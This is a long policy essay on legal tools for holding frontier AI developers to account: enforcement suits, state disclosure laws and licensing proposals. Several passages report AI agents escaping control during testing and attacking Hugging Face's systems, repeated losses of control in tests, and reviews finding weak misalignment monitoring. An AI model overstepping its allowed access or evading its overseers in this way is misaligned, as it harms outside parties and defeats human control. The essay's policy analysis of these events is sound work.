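Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, made a narrower proposal in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). Users of a company like Facebook give it personal data and can't check what happens to it, so they depend on the company much as patients depend on their doctors. Balkin argued that such companies should therefore owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors already owe loyalty to stockholders,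 who profit when the company exploits users' data. They also feared the idea would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking companies up. Balkin replied that directors must obey the law before they pursue profit, so a legal duty to users would come first. He seems right about the law, but a company whose revenue depends on exploiting data will still interpret a vague duty as narrowly as it can.

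An AI developer could owe Balkin's duties to its users, who tell chatbots a great deal about themselves. Those duties are harder to extend to a stranger whose computer an AI agent attacks, because the stranger never entrusted the company with anything. The law usually protects strangers by making careless people pay for the harm they do.

### Enforcement by a public officer

State attorneys general enforce the duties of charities' trustees, and a legislature could let them enforce an AI company's purpose too. They already have some of this power over OpenAI because a charity controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used that power to obtain safety terms when OpenAI restructured in 2025.

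Tallarita expects little from attorneys general, who he says are "too busy and understaffed" to police nonprofits. A 2016 survey by Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute supports him. It found only about 350 full-time staff in state charity offices nationwide. But there are more than a million charities to oversee and only about five frontier developers. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026) is one sign that states are assigning people to the work. Another is California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which names eight lawyers besides Attorney General Rob Bonta.

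Bonta filed that complaint against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July incident, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents spent two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Hugging Face chose not to sue. According to Agence France-Presse's *La Californie attaque OpenAI en justice pour défaut de sécurisation* (2026), Bonta says he can sue anyway because the situation endangers the general public. A public officer's power to sue is useful in such cases because a victim may have business reasons to stay on good terms with the company that harmed it.

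The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Neither claim depends on OpenAI's mission, so Bonta could have brought the same case against an ordinary corporation. This weakens the argument for a new duty to the public, at least where a company has already done damage.

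Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists what Bonta wants: orders to stop the practices and end the nuisance, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of any profits, and $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would come to

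80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. Judges can count violations differently, however. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting each misleading communication about its pelvic implants separately. Even so, the court orders probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

An attorney general can demand documents before suing, which private plaintiffs generally can't. But California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. A spokesperson quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says that OpenAI has dealt constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. If the spokesperson is right about the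 other labs, an order that binds only OpenAI could slow it down while its rivals continue. Attorneys general could sue the rivals too, but most attorneys general are elected and may prefer unpopular targets to large local employers.

### Suits by citizens, safety groups and employees

The Clean Water Act of 1972 lets private citizens sue a company that breaks the limits in its pollution permit, because Congress did not want to rely on officials alone to enforce environmental law. Citizens must give 60 days' notice and cannot sue if the government is already prosecuting the case diligently. The judge can order the company to stop, fine it and make it pay the plaintiffs' legal costs, but the fines go to the Treasury. Violations are often easy to prove, because permits set numerical limits and companies must report their own measurements. An AI law would need similar limits and reporting requirements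 for citizen suits to be as effective.

The Constitution also restricts who can sue in federal court. A plaintiff needs a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy, and Congress cannot waive this requirement. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by conservationists who hoped to revisit the habitats of endangered animals "some day". In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), it allowed a suit by people who had stopped using a river because a nearby plant was discharging mercury into it. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe seems closer to the conservationists, because the harm lies in the future and nearly everyone shares the fear. Under *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a safety group also cannot meet the injury requirement by spending its own money on the danger.

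State courts can be more generous. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's Supreme Court held that a group can sue under the unfair competition law if a business practice threatened its mission and forced it to divert staff time. The association had spent at least 200 hours responding to an insurer's policy. This ruling helps explain why AI safety groups have been suing in San Francisco. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) says the group claims to have diverted "dozens of hours" to briefing officials and the public. The group is seeking an order against unauthorised access to computers, but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely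 without merit". *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) reports that the four groups asking a court to stop five companies' new models also say they had to redirect resources. No court is yet known to have accepted this argument in an AI safety case.

Employees know more than any outside group and often know it sooner. A statute could let them sue and pay them for it, as the False Claims Act does for people who expose fraud against the government, who can receive 15 to 30% of what the government recovers. But 30% of a $400,000 penalty is $120,000, and an engineer with $5 million of company stock would lose $500,000 if the suit lowered the share price by a tenth. Penalties would have to be much larger for the reward to offset such a loss.

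Safety groups can also acquire some rights by buying shares. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) concludes that the leading AI companies all put money first when it is in tension with their missions. In *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), her announcement of the report, she expects stock market listings to weaken the missions further. But she also says that listing would expose the companies to shareholder activism and greater accountability under securities law.

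Shareholder activism has limited force at Anthropic, where the founders' votes can defeat any ordinary proposal, but securities law applies no matter who holds the votes. If a company told investors that it never released models that failed its safety tests, and then released one, investors who lost money when the truth came out could sue for fraud. They would have to show that the false statement mattered to investors and that the company made it knowingly or recklessly. Any damages would go to shareholders, not to the people the model hurt, and a company can reduce the risk of such suits by promising less.

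### A release after a failed test

Suppose a company has a written policy against releasing any model that can break into a hospital's network unaided. Its new model does so in six of ten trials. The directors read the results and then release the model. No statute sets a standard for the test, and the model has not yet hurt anyone.

| | Who could sue | What they would have to prove | What a court could order |
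|---|---|---|---|
| **Current PBC law** | Stockholders with a large enough stake | The directors had a conflict of interest, or no sensible person would have approved | Withdrawal of the model, but probably not damages |
| **Fiduciary duty to the public** | Someone who represents the people at risk | The directors put their own gain first or acted carelessly | Withdrawal, and damages if the statute allowed them |
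| **Public officer** | An attorney general | The company misled the public or endangered it | Withdrawal, penalties and surrender of profits |
| **Citizen suit** | An employee, an affected person or a safety group | The company broke a defined rule and, in federal court, injured the plaintiff | Withdrawal, fines and legal costs |

The stockholders would probably lose, because the directors were informed. A citizen suit would fail too unless the statute made the company's own policy binding. The attorney general would have the best chance of winning, particularly if the company had advertised its policy.

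None of them could act until they learned of the failed test, and in March only insiders would know about it. Recent cases have moved slowly even after the facts became public. Bonta sued about four months after the Hugging Face attack. Florida sued OpenAI in June (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026), and *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported only in late September that the state had asked for a temporary order against new models without independent guardrails. Final judgments take far longer. Santa Clara County's public nuisance suit against makers of lead paint began in 2000 and ended in a settlement in 2019.

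A judge can issue a temporary order within days if an employee alerts someone. But private plaintiffs usually have to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order proves wrong. If a month's delay would cost the company $500 million, no safety group could post the full amount, though judges can reduce it. California exempts public officers from this requirement, which is another advantage of enforcement by an attorney general. Even a quick order helps only if the company runs the model on its own computers and can switch it off, because if it has published the weights, other people will already have copies.

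### Abuse, insurance and the judge's task

California once let almost anyone sue on the public's behalf. Until 2004, people could sue under its unfair competition law without having been injured, and some lawyers sent small businesses, including car repair shops, demands for money over trivial violations. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, cites the history of lawsuit abuse to oppose new private rights to sue over AI. It argues that private suits should only provide remedies for people injured by wrongdoing.

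A rival could also abuse such a right. Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI, just as the Dodge brothers made cars that competed with Ford's. The rules for citizen suits would deter some of this abuse, because plaintiffs gain little money if fines go to the Treasury. But a rival might still fund a safety group's lawsuit if the suit could delay the leading model by three months. A court could require plaintiffs to disclose who is funding them, and the attorney general could get the first chance to take over the case.

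The threat of damages would probably deter directors less than it seems to, because companies buy insurance that pays directors' legal costs and settlements. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, in *Outside Director Liability* (2006), found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of listed American companies paid out of their own pockets. Insurers could charge reckless boards more, but Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found in *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) that insurers do little to monitor the companies they cover. If directors owed damages to everyone a model harmed, insurers might refuse to cover AI companies at all, and careful outsiders might be the first to decline a board seat. An order to withdraw a model avoids this problem because the company has to carry it out itself.

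Judges would find a claim based on the failed test easier to handle than a general claim that a company was unsafe. They would have to decide only whether the company broke its own policy, not how dangerous the model is, and they could appoint an expert to explain the results. But if a failed test is plaintiffs' best evidence, a company has a reason to run fewer tests or make them easier to pass. A wider right to sue could therefore leave everyone knowing less about a model's dangers, unless the law also specified which tests companies must run and report.

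## Mandatory disclosure of AI risks

A legislature can require AI developers to report what they know about their models' dangers even if no one has sued them. People who blame competition for the lack of restraint can support such a law because it applies to every large developer and costs little to obey. Supporters of purpose reform favor it because directors can hardly weigh dangers they don't know about, and because stockholders, customers and judges need facts to hold a company to its stated purpose.

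California turned to disclosure after a stricter bill failed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its advice on "trust but verify". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state bills by then emphasized transparency more and liability less. Newsom signed one of them, SB 53, in September 2025. According to Brookings, much of SB 53 requires what the big companies already claimed to do, which makes competition fairer.

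### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois now have disclosure laws with nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
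|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Governor signed it on 6 July 2026 |
| **What companies publish** | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | Much the same |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or be badly hurt | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | As in California |
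| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes, for staff who work on safety risks | None in the act itself | Yes |
| **Independent audit** | Optional | Optional | Every year |

The safety framework is the most important document. In it, SB 53 requires a company to explain how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, and how it protects the model's weights. The framework must also include models that only the company's own staff use. The law covers only catastrophic risks, such as a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

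A large developer must also follow the framework it publishes. In the earlier example, the company has a policy against releasing any model that can break into a hospital's network unaided. If that policy is in its framework and it releases such a model anyway, California's attorney general can seek a penalty without proving that the model hurt anyone. But the state can collect at most $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois enforces its rules in a very similar way.

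SB 53 bars companies from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general or to a manager with power to fix it. Engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with safety get less protection. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter. That could matter for directors' duties, because a board that receives such reports cannot later claim ignorance. New York's legislators dropped whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act before it became final, though the state's general whistleblower law still applies.

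The incident-reporting rules set deadlines but cover a narrow range of incidents. In California, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The attack on Hugging Face in July injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, mentions assessments that state laws may be ill-equipped for the kind of incidents OpenAI has reported to European regulators. California also keeps incident reports confidential and publishes only an anonymised annual summary, which is of little use to stockholders or customers.

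Illinois is the only state that requires an audit. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that some drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside checks, but legislators removed them. Dunne (2026) thinks the three laws look deliberately coordinated, with California supplying transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audits.

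### What a listed company must tell investors

Securities law also requires disclosures from companies that sell shares to the public. They must describe the main risks to their business, trends that may affect their results, and important lawsuits. The usual test is whether a fact is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

Under this test, danger to other people matters only to the extent that it affects the company. Suppose a model could attack hospitals on its own and do $5 billion of damage, of which its developer expects to pay $20 million. If the developer is worth $1.5 trillion, that is one 75,000th of its value. Its lawyers could reasonably call the danger immaterial, unless they expected a scandal to drive customers away. Under SB 53, the same danger would count as catastrophic because the damage exceeds $1 billion.

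Securities law also allows companies to stay silent about more. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule unless it makes something the company did say misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rule on the prompt reporting of material cyberattacks covers attacks on a company's own systems, not attacks by its models on others' systems.

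The state laws cover the right facts, but their penalties are weak. Penalties under securities law are much larger, because investors who prove fraud can recover their losses, which could run to billions of dollars at a company of Anthropic's size. Securities law therefore gives directors a strong reason to be accurate, but only about a fairly narrow set of facts.

### From publication to a changed decision

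Disclosing a risk does not by itself reduce it. For outsiders to change a company's decision, four things must happen: the disclosure must describe the danger clearly, that description must survive redaction, someone must be able to check it, and someone must be able to penalize the company for ignoring the danger. If each has an independent 70% chance of happening, the chance of all four is only 24%.

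Writing the document may also change a decision without help from outsiders, if it makes managers look for problems. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers (automated filters that detect dangerous requests). It isn't clear whether Anthropic found the gap through its work on the report.

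Vague wording is the most common weakness. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover finding, analysing and reducing risks and governing the whole process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 50% for a decent but incomplete treatment and 100% for an exemplary one. Commitments worded as "we may consider" scored lower than those worded as "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

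Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 16%. Cohere scored the lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better without devising new provisions. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let the whole industry relax its standards together.

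The researchers set a deliberately demanding benchmark and assessed the companies' wording rather than their conduct, which can differ. xAI, for instance, had promised to share its test results but then released Grok 4 without the document that should have contained them. Rankings also depend on what the assessor counts. Meta scored 21% in this study but only 5% from AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study, had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Still, the finding about vagueness does not depend on the exact scores, because readers can check the phrases themselves.

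The frameworks in the study were written before SB 53 took effect, and the law may have given companies a reason to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange about the "frontier compliance framework" that Anthropic published in addition to its main safety policy. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, complained that it contains no binding provisions on models Anthropic uses internally. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, and said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. Both may be right, because a company can want a strict law and still be cautious about what it promises once breaking a promise carries a penalty.

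Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates the problem of redaction. The evaluation group METR read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which an investor who read only that version could not have known.

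METR could check the report only because Anthropic let it. For that October review, the company could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but a company with worse results might have used the veto. An earlier review, METR (2026), found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not support its conclusion, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the danger from the models of mid-July was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outside review has clearly improved what readers know, but it is harder to tell whether it has changed any decision about a model.

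Even a reader who finds a serious fault may be able to do little about it. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's publication duties, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a company breaking its own framework. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify* that how California settles such questions will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

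Voluntary disclosure can also put the most candid company at a disadvantage. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses several alarming facts in the August report that Anthropic did not have to reveal, including a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. A rival that kept quiet about a similar lapse would have escaped the criticism. A law requiring every developer to report such lapses in the same form would remove this disadvantage, but current state laws let companies decide much of what their reports contain.

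### Evidence from mines and factories

In 2010 Congress required listed mine owners to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Those records were already on a government website, so the law mainly changed who was likely to see them. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett, 2017) compared mines covered by the law with other mines, before and after the change. Citations for safety violations at the covered mines fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, relative to the other mines. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%.

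The fall in productivity suggests that owners gave up some output for safety, even though their unlisted rivals had no duty to disclose. Evidently the owners could bear a loss of that size and still compete. A year's pause in AI development would cost far more, so the study supports disclosure only as a way to get modest precautions.

The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, makes American factories report how much of each listed chemical they release every year. *Pollution as News* (James Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the news later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries. Investors may have caused the cuts, but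 the same companies could also have faced the most pressure from neighbours and regulators.

The factories report their own figures, and some of the reported improvement may not be real. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton, in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), compared the reports with readings from government air monitors. The readings did not always show the large drops in pollution that factories reported, and the pattern of digits in the figures for lead and nitric acid suggested inaccurate reporting.

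Disclosure worked in these industries under conditions that AI only partly meets. Mines and factories reported frequent events in standard units, so readers could compare results across sites and years. Federal inspectors also visited the mines and wrote the citations. An AI framework is a prose document written by the company it describes, and the catastrophes it covers are so rare that several years without one would be little evidence of safety. One advantage for AI is that there are only about five frontier developers, so a few analysts could read everything they publish.

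A count of smaller failures, such as OpenAI's losses of control over agents in tests, would be more comparable to the mining data. If every developer had to count such events by the same definition, and an inspector could look at the logs, investors and directors could see whether the number was rising. But minor incidents may be a poor guide to the chance of a disaster, and companies might test less to keep the count down.

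### A substitute for stronger law, or preparation for it

Some advocates of regulation worry that disclosure lets legislators feel they have dealt with the problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation point out that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. OpenAI has endorsed the three state laws as the basis of a national standard, according to MultiState, and industries seldom endorse rules that would burden them much.

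A federal disclosure law can shield companies from some lawsuits, as happened with tobacco. Congress required warnings on cigarette packets in 1965 and stopped states from demanding different ones. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a later version of the law also barred some claims by smokers that the companies had failed to warn them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would also have overridden some state laws, could have had a similar effect.

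Defenders of disclosure reply that legislators cannot write good standards for a technology they know little about. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The Toxics Release Inventory supports this view. Its early reports showed that factories were releasing more than 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and supporters of stricter limits used that figure when Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990.

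The short history of the state laws also supports the reply that disclosure prepares for stronger rules. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 before SB 53 passed, so SB 53 did not displace it, and within a year of SB 53's passage Illinois had enacted the audit requirement that California left out. But disclosure leads to stronger rules only if officials learn what they need to know. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI says that companies' voluntary reports "have proven insufficient", and wants mandatory incident reports backed by a power to investigate. A disclosure law would be less likely to become a substitute for stronger rules if it included that power, left stricter state laws in place and set a date by which the legislature had to vote on binding standards.

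## Licensing AI developers as banks and utilities are licensed

A licensing law would require a company to get an official's approval before releasing a model, whereas the state disclosure laws let it release one while officials are still reviewing its reports.

A licence can serve both kinds of reform. Every competitor needs one, so a company that keeps to the conditions doesn't lose customers to a rival that ignores them. The conditions can also include duties to the public, which directors would have to meet even at shareholders' expense, since obeying the law comes before profit. Investors who might otherwise vote out a cautious board would have a reason to keep it, because they would lose a great deal if the company lost its licence.

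*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, is an early statement of the idea of licensing AI developers. It argues that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that a released model is hard to keep safe, and that its abilities can spread quickly. It proposes safety standards and a duty to register and report, and considers several ways to enforce them, including licences for frontier models. Banks and utilities have needed licences for more than a century, and those licences carry duties well beyond the safety of a single product.

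### How a bank gets and keeps its charter

A group that wants to open a national bank in the United States applies to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, part of the Treasury, for a charter. The group submits a business plan, financial projections and details of the proposed directors and managers. The Comptroller considers whether these people are competent, whether the bank has enough capital for its plans, and whether it can make a profit safely. Nearly every new bank also needs deposit insurance from a second agency, which must consider the managers' character and fitness, the risk to the insurance fund and the needs of the community.

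Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses first. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million, of which $92 million came from depositors and $8 million from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay $5 million, the shareholders bear the whole loss, but if borrowers fail to repay $10 million, the bank can no longer pay its depositors in full. Regulators therefore set a minimum amount of capital, which is higher for riskier loans.

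Examiners inspect each bank every 12 to 18 months, and teams of examiners work on site at the largest banks all year. They grade a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on matters such as its capital, management and ability to pay depositors on demand. The bank is not allowed to reveal its grade, but a bad one can lead to closer supervision, higher insurance premiums and a refusal to let the bank expand.

The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 added a public duty for banks. Regulators assess how well each bank meets the credit needs of the places where it operates, including poorer neighbourhoods, and publish a grade. They can't fine a bank for a poor record, but the duty has some force over banks that want to grow, because regulators consider the record whenever a bank asks to merge or open a branch.

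Bank regulators can also ban a person from the industry. They must show that the person broke the law, breached a fiduciary duty or followed an unsafe practice, and that the conduct harmed the bank or its depositors or enriched the person. They must also show that the person was dishonest or acted with wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

### The utility's bargain

A company that wants to supply a town with electricity usually needs a certificate of public convenience and necessity from a state commission. The company must show that the public needs the service, and the commission can refuse if another company already provides it. Once certified, the company must serve every customer in its territory who will pay the approved price, and it cannot withdraw without permission.

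The commission sets prices that cover the company's reasonable running costs and a fair return on its investment. If the running costs are $300 million a year, the company has invested $1 billion and the allowed return is 9%, it may collect

$300 million + 9% × $1 billion = $390 million.

The utility accepts a limit on its profits, and in return the commission keeps competitors out. This removes almost all competitive pressure. If the utility spends another $20 million a year on safety and the commission considers the expense reasonable, customers pay for it and have no cheaper supplier to turn to.

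### What would carry over to AI

The fitness test, resident examiners and the power to remove officers are the easiest measures to apply to AI developers, because none of them requires a precise measure of how dangerous a model is. For instance, an agency could ask how a proposed chief executive had handled past incidents even if it did not yet know how to test models for deception.

Price control suits AI developers poorly because the main worry is that they will harm people, not that they will overcharge them. Regulated returns could also speed up the race. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962) that a utility whose allowed return exceeds its cost of capital gains by investing more than it needs to. An AI developer that could raise money at 6% and earn 9% on whatever it built would have a reason to buy more chips, the kind of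 spending that limits on pace are meant to restrain. Protection from competitors would reduce the number of companies in the race, but it would also entrench those already in it.

The duty to serve everyone also suits AI developers poorly, since they should refuse to help someone build a weapon. A narrower duty modelled on the Community Reinvestment Act would work better. A developer might have to give hospitals and water companies early access to models that find security flaws, and the regulator could consider its record on this when the developer next asked to release a model.

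Bank capital requirements have no agreed counterpart in AI regulation. Regulators set them using long records of how often borrowers default, and no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. A catastrophe could also cost far more than the company is worth, so no realistic amount of capital would cover it.

Capital might still be useful for keeping a company solvent during a halt. Regulators could require a company with running costs of $6 billion a month to hold $18 billion in reserve, enough to survive three months without selling its main product. The reserve would not pay for a disaster, but managers would find it harder to say that the company could not afford to stop. Regulators would also be less afraid that ordering a halt would bankrupt the company.

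### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. As in the other two December bills, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up the system. Independent verification organisations, rather than government staff, would do the testing.

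*Check Before Launch*, a memo from the centrist think tank Third Way, also considers making CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI office, the gatekeeper instead of leaving the testing to outsiders. It calls direct government regulation "a straightforward solution" because the roles are familiar.

Much would depend on whether developers had to prove their models safe or the regulator had to prove them dangerous. Drug companies must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. If AI developers had to meet a similar standard of safety, they probably couldn't release any models. Even METR, which thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low, did not think the company's evidence could rule out misalignment. But if the regulator had to prove that a model was dangerous, a model whose faults nobody understood would pass. A workable test would probably fall between the two,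 such as requiring a model's safeguards to withstand a specified set of attacks.

The law must also specify what happens when testing runs late. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that under OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, CAISI, the evaluator, could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. Under a licensing law without such a deadline, a company would have to wait for approval. Delays at an understaffed agency would then cost companies money, giving them a reason to ask Congress to expand it.

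### Approval without a statute

Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) traces how this came about. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI which stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared it for a broad launch. By early August, the administration had reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for such models, but it declined to publish the framework.

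The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that a president can make such decisions alone, in secret and without authority from Congress. The president could, for example, hold back one company's model and clear a competitor's in which his family had invested. The think tank wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models but require disclosure and court review.

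Five Democratic senators, including Schiff, wrote to the administration in August about what Sen. Warner's office (2026) called its "unpredictable oversight". Their letter asked which officials decide on releases and under what legal authority (Sen. Gillibrand's office, 2026).

Even if every decision so far was sound, approval without published criteria does little to relieve competitive pressure. A company considering two more months of safety work currently can't tell whether its rivals will have to do the same.

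### Licensing the model or the company

The MONITOR Act would license models rather than the companies that develop them, unlike bank charters and utility certificates, which are issued to companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that rules for frontier AI should mainly apply to the companies that develop it. They did not specifically propose licences, and they left open whether the duties should be as light as disclosure or as heavy as the oversight of nuclear plants, but their reasons are relevant to what a licence should cover.

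Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than drug manufacturing, because attackers keep finding ways around the safeguards of models already in use, and the developer has to keep watching for them. A drugmaker's carelessness rarely makes a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory, but a failure in a bank's processes may make a safe product risky overnight. Some dangers also don't come from any particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, overlook a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such things.

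A law that covers models must also define which models it applies to. The usual test is the computing power used in training, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's small o1-mini, from 2024, was better at coding than many frontier models and almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count the computing power used to produce a model's training data or spent on failed attempts, and when an altered model becomes a new one. If the law instead applied to models with known dangerous traits, developers would have a reason not to look for those traits.

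Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. A developer might try to split its spending among several companies, but courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one. A more serious problem is that companies well behind the frontier may eventually be able to build dangerous models for much less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer.

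The July escape of OpenAI's agents is a reason to license companies and not just their releases, because it happened during a test, which a release licence would not have covered. But if a regulator's only sanction were to revoke a company's licence, it would hesitate to use it against a developer that thousands of businesses rely on. Bank regulators avoid this problem by requiring separate approvals for steps such as mergers, in addition to a charter. An AI law could similarly require a company licence and separate approvals for large training runs and releases.

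The July version of the FRONTIER Act already covered companies based on the models they trained. The summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines a frontier developer as any entity that has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a commentary on the bill, says the larger developers would have been listed on a public register and would have told the Commerce Department who owned them. A licensing agency would need both the register and the ownership records.

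### Private certification that companies can decline

Ball suggested a more voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise private bodies to certify AI developers, and developers could choose whether to apply. Those that met the standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Private certifiers could pay engineers more than the government does and revise their standards without waiting for a legislature.

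A company's decision to join would depend on how much it fears being sued. If the standards cost $300 million a year to meet, a company that expects to pay $500 million a year in damages for misuse would apply, but one that expects to pay $100 million would not. Companies that stayed out could still rush, so certification would ease competition only if nearly every rival joined. The liability protection would also leave some victims of misuse with nobody able to compensate them.

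Certifiers might also compete for clients by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and gave top grades to many securities that later collapsed. Under Ball's proposal, the government could withdraw a lenient certifier's authority, but only after detecting the leniency.

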